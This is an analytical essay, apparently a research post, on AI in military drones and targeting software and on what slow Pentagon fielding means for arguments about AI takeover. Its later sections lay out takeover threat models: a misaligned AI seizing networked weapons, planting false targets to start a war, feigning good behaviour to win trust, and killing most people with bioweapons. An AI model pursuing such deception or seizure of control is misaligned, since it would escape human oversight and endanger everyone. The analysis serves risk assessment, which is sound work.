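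Ukraine has since put the technology on more drones, including large numbers of short-range FPV drones in 2025 and medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (July 2026) reported that an interceptor whose makers had used more than 10,000 videos of Shahed drones now brought them down nearly every time. Shaheds are probably easier to hit than ground targets, because they have a known shape and fly against open sky, while a truck can hide under trees. Nobody seems to have published a newer overall rate for attack drones. The 70 to 80 percent figure may now be too low or too high, since Russian jamming has changed as well.

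Guidance modules leave the choice of target to people, and that choice is much harder to automate. A drone would have to tell a working tank from a wrecked one, and a soldier from a civilian. The object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers do much worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene run far too slowly on that hardware. AI vision systems can also be easy to fool. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

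How much a drone can do without people depends heavily on its size. Steckler thinks a large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed companion for fighter jets, could soon carry the computers and sensors it needs to operate autonomously. He thinks the US military may end up with many cheap drones that people control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

Russia's V2U drone may already be an exception. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes it as fully autonomous, but the same paper states that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* claims that Russia has "likely" used one such system in combat. This more cautious claim is easier to believe, but even if it is right, Russia and Ukraine still rely mainly on the millions of drones people fly.

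Coordinated groups of drones have made less progress than single drones. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law plans to develop swarms in the last of five stages, after final-approach guidance, bombing and navigation without satellites, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*. The company's chief executive said in January 2026 that the state of swarming was "overstated", even though the company would gain from exaggerating it. The groups now in use still have at least one pilot.

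The Pentagon gave this work to a new unit, Task Force Easy, which leads a project called Swarm Forge. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, said in October that the unit was starting with piloted FPV attack drones (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). The task force began under DAWG, which has since become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare.

### How many people the drones still need

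Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, or one for every 60 FPV drones its armed forces received that year. It was still recruiting even as AI guidance became common. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. New users can reportedly learn to operate the TFL-1 module in about ten seconds, so it adds almost nothing to a pilot's training, but it also replaces little of it.

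Guidance reduces the number of flights a unit needs. Getting 100 drones to their targets takes about 667 flights at a success rate of 15 percent, but only 133 at 75 percent. Every flight still takes a pilot, but the pilots' work per successful arrival drops by four-fifths. A force can therefore achieve the same effect with far fewer people, even if none of its drones can fight alone. Ukraine has instead used the saving to attack more targets, and it still wants more pilots.

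Having one person fly several drones would cut the number of pilots more sharply than the size of the crew. With the crew CSIS describes, five drones need five pilots and three other people. If one pilot could fly all five, the crew would only halve, from eight to four, because somebody would still have to watch the sensors, prepare the explosives and decide on the attack.

That also leaves out the engineers in Ukraine who spend hours making new AI software work with drones from factories, workshops and 3D printers. Medium and larger drones often need a catapult, and a representative of an American company told Steckler that the catapults there reliably break after about 20 launches. At that rate, a unit that launches ten such drones a day needs a repair or a new catapult every other day.

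The United States is also training people, though it is unclear whether it is training enough. At Ukraine's ratio, the 200,000 drones in the Drone Dominance Program would require about 3,300 new pilots. The Army's three-week course runs 12 times in two years, so each class would have to produce nearly 280 pilots to train them all. The Marine Corps also has six courses, lasting from two to 15 days, and a peacetime force uses up drones much more slowly than Ukraine does. But Ukrainian soldiers consider three months the minimum training time, and operators of the Army's larger drones train for at least a year before they fly real missions.

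### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon policy also keeps people involved. The 2012 Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. An FPV drone that steers itself to a truck does not meet this definition if its pilot chose the truck.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Steckler calls the policy deliberately loose. The phrase could mean that a person must approve each strike, or that a commander can exercise enough judgment in advance by sending drones to attack any radar within a certain area for an hour. The directive bans neither arrangement outright. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon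 office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Its firmer requirements concern design and use:

- Controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the machine performs, according to the text of Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.
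- Operators must be able to see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- The people who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.
- Testing must show that weapons work as intended. Weapons must also stay within geographical limits and allow people to stop them, as Senator Ruben Gallego summarised the policy in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026).

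The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process. Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the process. The Pentagon would not discuss reviews of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The rules for a particular war may slow a strike more than the directive does. Pilots told Steckler that permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A Switchblade 600 can fly for 40 minutes, so it would have run out of power during an hour-long wait for permission.

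On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. A veteran of such policy work told Breaking Defense that the deadline was feasible if the changes were modest. Gallego worried that a rushed version could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment. Three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new directive, though Hegseth may have submitted one without publishing it.

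The debate is no longer only about drones. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike may happen in that software. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

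### Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to allow its AI model, Claude, to be used in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected that limit on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

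The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge later temporarily blocked that designation, according to Hoodline's *Trump Fast Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026). Trump's June memorandum went further and ordered an end to contracts with companies that restrict how the Pentagon uses their technology.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, see problems in letting a private company set such policy, but also argue that the Pentagon has weakened its own claim to be the only judge because it lacks the staff and methods to test the models independently. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but the Pentagon missed both deadlines for setting them up.

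The dispute probably had little direct effect on small drones, which cannot carry the computers that a model like Claude needs. It mattered more for software that runs on a military command's computers and helps choose targets. Even there, one company's refusal had limited effect, because by 1 May the Pentagon had raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

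### Targeting software moved much faster

The United States began its strikes on Iran the day after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limit. Central Command used Claude to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System platform, which combines satellite images and other intelligence.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses such images, said staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day before automation. Software that recognises objects in images raised this to 1,000, the official said, and Claude raised it to 5,000 by streamlining the operators' work. This increase of at least fiftyfold took years, as the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017.

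Software has several advantages over a drone. One installation can serve a whole command, and an update reaches every user without a factory, a battery or a launch crew. The analysts kept working within an existing chain of command, so the Pentagon did not have to train thousands of units first. A computer at headquarters is also free of the weight limits, mud and jamming that limit a small drone.

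American forces could not strike targets as fast as their software could process them. They struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day, while Maven could process up to 5,000 a day. Each strike still needed a weapon, something to launch it and people to prepare both. Faster targeting may have helped commanders choose better targets or find them sooner, but it could not multiply the number of strikes by 50.

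It also puts pressure on the people who check the results. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). American doctrine calls for positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a strike. If these checks took one person five minutes per target, 5,000 targets would take 417 hours, or a full day's work for 52 people. A large command could spare that many. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which would require 83 people checking at all times. Careful review is still possible at that speed, but only if the military assigns enough staff.

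In the latest public test of accuracy, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. At Maven's rate, 2,000 of 5,000 identifications would be wrong before anyone reviewed them. The current figure may be much better, because the models have improved a great deal since and objects in a test are not the same as approved targets. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, many of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a distinct AI error. Faster software can still pass such mistakes along before anyone notices them. No public record shows how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

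## What the record implies for arguments about AI takeover

Replicator's slow progress suggests that AI will not run an army for some time. That ought to make it harder for AI systems to take over, or gain lasting control over people, than writers who worry about a takeover often assume when they picture an army that AI already runs or soon will. How much harder depends on what the AI would need weapons for, and on whether the pace of the 2020s continues once AI can do the planning and engineering.

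### What takeover arguments assume about weapons

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI no more capable than people could defeat humanity through numbers. He assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. He estimated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He expects people to let AI run many robots and weapons because they will benefit, but he doesn't think a takeover requires this. He suggests that AI systems could get people to rent property for them through deception, threats or rewards, then run servers and build weapons there under a human owner's name.

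*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, places military automation after the arrival of superhuman AI. In the version that ends badly, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people could still shut it down and have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they overcome their discomfort at taking people out of the loop. By the end of that year, AI-run factories in lightly regulated special zones are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030 Agent-5's successor kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

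The same scenario has an appendix on coups led by people. A coup normally needs soldiers who are willing to fight, and soldiers can refuse. That protection disappears once an army of AI-controlled drones is stronger than the human army, because whoever has the AI's loyalty controls the drones.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar view of military power without assuming that AI is misaligned or far smarter than people. A country with fully automated industry would need no defence workers to build its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

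None of these works discusses Replicator, and Steckler's close examination of it does not discuss takeover. The takeover arguments also don't depend heavily on current weapons purchases, because Karnofsky, Binder and *AI 2027* all place the arrival of most of the robots after AGI.

### The argument from slow fielding

Replicator's record could still support an argument about what a misaligned AI would find when it first appeared:

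1. Militaries run by people automate slowly.
2. AGI may arrive soon.
3. There will therefore be little autonomous force for a misaligned AI to seize.
4. To take over by force, it would need a post-AGI robot buildout or people who help it.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 responds to this shortage by behaving well for more than two years while people help build the robots. So even if the whole argument is right, slow fielding might affect when and how a takeover happens more than how likely it is to succeed.

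### Will militaries stay slow?

Some of the delay has nothing to do with technology. The US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013, and Steckler notes that it did not settle on the current version until June 2025. A new way of fighting is a bigger change than a fitness test, so adopting one could easily take longer than 12 years.

Drone purchases sped up in 2026 under the Drone Dominance Program, but most of the new drones need a pilot and someone to prepare them for launch. They add a lot of firepower but little that an AI could use by itself, so the rise in orders weakens the argument less than one might expect from the totals.

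A major war would probably also increase the number of drones faster than their autonomy. Steckler expects it to push the American military towards cheap, less capable drones that it could field immediately, with piloted models far outnumbering semi-autonomous ones, as in Ukraine. But he allows that a war much larger and faster than any so far, with most troops away from the front, might persuade commanders to give up their authority over individual strikes.

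Rivalry could have the same effect without a war. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems each warn their own government about the other side's weapons, and both governments speed up. Commanders currently lose little by refusing to remove people from decisions. Refusing would be much harder if they believed that an enemy had already removed people and would win as a result. The slow pace depends partly on this choice, which an AI advising commanders could influence.

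### Comparing the calendars

How many autonomous weapons a misaligned AI would find in service depends on when it appears. In *AI 2027*, the AI that overtakes human researchers is already misaligned, because its training did not give the highest scores to perfect honesty. The table compares dates from that scenario and Karnofsky's later one with the Pentagon's plans.

| Date | Event | Kind of date |
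|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | An AI surpasses every human AI researcher | Scenario |
| 1 October 2027 | AutoWarCom begins initial operations | Pentagon plan |
| January 2028 | The Pentagon has bought 200,000 small attack drones | Pentagon plan |
| End of 2028 | AI-run factories make a million robots a month | Scenario |
| Late 2029 | AI-run industrial zones spread around the world | Scenario |
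| Mid-2030 | Misaligned AI kills most people | Scenario |
| Around 2036 | The first human-level AI arrives | Karnofsky's assumption |

If AutoWarCom opens on time, it will have less than three years before the scenario's attack in mid-2030. Replicator had 24 months to deliver thousands of drones and delivered hundreds. A new headquarters with a small staff is unlikely to field a large autonomous force by mid-2030, even with far more money. On this timeline, a misaligned AI would find plenty of piloted drones but few weapons that could fight without people, apart from any it had persuaded people to build.

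By 2036, AutoWarCom would have been open for more than eight years. The Fire Scout helicopter took about eight years to go from urgent request to clearance for operations, so even a slow purchase could be complete by then. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If it arrives near 2050, even the Pentagon's largest programmes, which take more than 12 years on average, would have time to deliver autonomous ships and aircraft. The argument from slow fielding is therefore most convincing to people who expect AGI soonest.

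The dates in *AI 2027* were uncertain from the start. According to a companion post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. He still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. A delay of a year or two would not change the comparison much, but a ten-year delay would.

### What could an AI seize?

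To use a weapon remotely, an AI would need a connection to it. Somebody must also have fuelled or charged the weapon, armed it and put it where it can launch. An FPV drone in a storeroom meets none of these conditions, but a large uncrewed boat already at sea and linked to a command network may meet them all.

The number of machines matters less than how people connect them. Suppose an army has 200,000 piloted drones, each with a separate controller, and 2,000 uncrewed boats and aircraft under one control program. An intruder who breaks into a pilot's controller gains one drone, while one who breaks into the shared program could gain all 2,000 boats and aircraft.

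Replicator's software problems offered some accidental protection against takeover. The Pentagon struggled to fit the new systems into its existing command structures, according to Responsible Statecraft, and drones that work poorly with a network are harder to seize through it. But the Pentagon is trying to fix these problems with common standards and a single manager. If it succeeds, the force will become more useful to its commanders and to anyone else who gains control of the software. Using separate access controls and weapons that can reject unusual orders would reduce the danger.

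Disabling weapons would also be easier than commanding them. In May 2025, more than a dozen Navy drone boats went idle together during a test without being attacked. An AI defending a data centre might not need an army if it could stop most of the machines that people sent against it. Part of Karnofsky's argument is that AI systems might get far enough into computer networks to "disable or control" most of other people's equipment.

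An AI could also influence weapons it does not control. American commanders in Iran already worked from target lists that software had helped generate and rank. A misaligned AI could leave some threats off such a list, or add a target with false evidence, and human crews would act on the list. The deception could not last long if crews kept finding nothing where the software showed an enemy, but it might still be enough to start a war or protect a hidden site. A force consisting only of piloted drones therefore offers limited safety if the pilots and their commanders all depend on the same AI for information.

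Institutions that are slow to adopt a system can also be slow to abandon it. Steckler describes how the Army kept trying to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, though it was clear early on that the pairing did not help in combat. Officers had few ways to report that it wasn't working, and the Army promoted people who reported success. If a targeting program began to behave suspiciously, the same habits could keep it in service. One failed drone project is limited evidence for this, since fear of losing control would be a much stronger reason to act than disappointment with a drone.

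### Takeover without a robot army

People could supply the military force an AI lacks. Officials in *AI 2027* worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about its joining a foreign adversary. The scenario compares this to Hernán Cortés's destruction of the Aztec capital with an army mostly of local allies. An AI with valuable technology to offer might find a government willing to protect it, and that government would already have soldiers, aircraft and perhaps nuclear weapons.

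The helper could also be someone trying to seize power personally. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, a reader argued that people who attempted a coup with AI would have to trust it to take power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. Slow fielding of autonomous weapons makes such a coup harder because its leaders would still need human soldiers, but it gives less protection against someone who already commands them.

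A takeover using biological weapons would not require an army. In *AI 2027* the weapons spread silently through the population before a chemical spray triggers them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could build defences against this. He estimated that better indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings telling infected people to quarantine by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so if each case of a disease would otherwise infect 15 people, it would infect fewer than one and the outbreak would die out. Constant genetic sequencing of viruses could also reveal a pathogen spreading without symptoms.

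People would have to build these defences in time and keep the AI from controlling them. In the scenario, AI has captured the government and the media by 2030, so it might well run the sequencing laboratories too. Buterin's reply is stronger if the attack comes before AI has that much influence.

An AI that killed everyone would also need robotic infrastructure to mine ore, repair power lines and replace computer chips when they fail. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* states this requirement in its title. *Introducing AI 2027* puts the earliest move against people at 2030 for this reason, after AI has automated enough of the economy "to survive without us".

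Attack drones cannot do that work. A few thousand capable repair robots might keep one power station running, but two hundred thousand attack drones could not. For a takeover that ends in extinction, the pace of industrial automation therefore matters more than how fast the Pentagon buys weapons, and Replicator provides little evidence about industry. A takeover that kept people alive and working would not need the robots at first. Karnofsky also counts that as defeat, because he includes outcomes in which AI enslaves or forcibly contains humanity.

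### Which of Replicator's barriers would AGI remove?

| Barrier | Replicator's experience | Likely effect of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Some systems were unfinished when officials chose them | Much faster, though engineers must still build prototypes |
| Software | Mixed groups of machines did not work together reliably | Largely solved on big machines, harder on small drones |
| Paperwork | Reviews, contracts and briefings took months | Almost instant, except for people's decisions |
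| Testing | Boats still had basic faults a month before the deadline | Fewer trials, but some physical ones |
| Training | Units received little guidance | Far fewer pilots to train, but commanders and launch crews still need practice |
| Parts and factories | The main drone's maker was building only 40 a month at first | A limit until new factories open |
| Law and money | Congress passed the first budget seven months after launch | A limit while people hold these powers |
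| Consent | The services resisted paying for the drones | A limit unless AI can persuade or bypass people |

AGI would probably make the largest difference in software. Developers now rely on huge amounts of data. The driverless-car company Waymo has data from more than 500,000 hours of real driving, according to Steckler, and still uses remote human operators in difficult situations. No military has comparable data for battlefields it has never seen. But a Ukrainian recruit needs only about three months to learn to fly an FPV drone acceptably. An AI that learned as well as a person could do the same, and its owner could then copy it to every drone of that type.

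Small drones could not carry the computer needed to run an AGI. They would have to contact a bigger computer by radio or use a simpler program. An AGI could write a better program of this kind than people can, but nobody knows how much better.

Much of the time spent on paperwork goes to writing, which AGI could speed up, but people make the decisions. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that he left a meeting with House appropriators feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". They had wanted a line-by-line account of his budget. AGI could have produced that account overnight, but the appropriators could still have refused the money.

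Testing lies in between. AGI could run millions of simulated missions and find faults like the ones that caused the boats to collide off California, but it would need some real trials to be sure that the simulations matched real waves, mud and jamming. Commanders would also want to see results for themselves, and Steckler writes that the speed of human evaluators limits approval as much as the speed of the technology does. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* makes the same objection to Karnofsky's picture, arguing that even with human-level AI, a physical product must go through several designs and needs parts, trials and official approval.

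Factories would take longest to change, and some weapons in *AI 2027* would need a much larger expansion than the Switchblade did. *AI 2027* suggests a few thousand undersea drones that could follow enemy nuclear submarines. The closest known Replicator system is Anduril's Dive-LD, which was not designed to chase submarines. At the planned 200 a year and $2.5 million each, building 3,000 would take 15 years and cost $7.5 billion.

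Builders of AI data centres are already competing with drone makers for parts. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy told Steckler that his company's ships need the same Caterpillar engines that data-centre builders buy in bulk for their generators. An AGI could redesign the ship around another engine, but a factory would still have to make that engine.

Legal limits and requirements for human consent would last as long as people could enforce them. Binder thinks stopping automation completely would be very hard, since any state or country that refused robots would see its neighbours grow rich. "Someone would say yes," he writes. The pressure would be even stronger for weapons, because a government that refused them could lose a war as well as income. Still, a vote or a commander's approval takes the same time whether the request comes from a person or an AI. If people kept those powers and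 used them independently, AGI could not speed up their decisions just by being clever.

### Is past speed any guide after AGI?

Binder thinks history is a poor guide here because human labour has always limited production. A second factory is of little use today without workers to run it. If robots can do the work, and factories can make more robots, the limit disappears. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in six weeks.

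To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used US government tables from 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in under two years if construction time is included. The calculation assumes no new technology. *AI 2027* reaches a similar figure by comparing a factory's output with its weight. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and *AI 2027* estimates that the building weighs well under a million tons. A factory that made robots and machinery instead of cars might therefore reproduce itself in less than a year.

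A stock of 1,000 robots that doubled every year would still take ten years to reach a million. A faster buildout has to begin by converting existing factories, and *AI 2027* assumes that AI could do this about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. Binder expects a slower start, with total output taking several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

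Both accounts depend on people at the beginning. In *AI 2027*, workers build the first factories while the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Davidson and MacAskill's first phase is also human labour directed by AI, followed by machines that can reproduce themselves and then by manufacturing with atomic precision. A robot buildout is therefore not really an alternative to human helpers, because at first it needs millions of them, most of whom would not know they were helping a misaligned AI.

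Sceptics reply that intelligence cannot remove every delay, and *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes their view that factory construction and regulation would keep AI from changing the economy too quickly. Replicator supports them on regulation, since the Pentagon's second-ranking official could hurry her own staff but not Congress. Its evidence on factories is more mixed. AeroVironment raised Switchblade production sixfold in a year without AGI, which is faster than Binder's yearly doubling. A single company can do this by drawing parts and workers from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do. The first robot factories could also draw on the rest of the economy, and *AI 2027* expects them to grow faster for that reason.

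The Pentagon's past pace is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast people will make the decisions still left to them, but a poor guide to how fast work will go once AGI can take it over. It also doesn't show how long people would keep making those decisions. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which is fair if the question is how large the economy will eventually become. But those years could decide the outcome of a takeover, because people could still discover during them that an AI was misaligned and stop building robots for it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 uses that time to earn people's trust.
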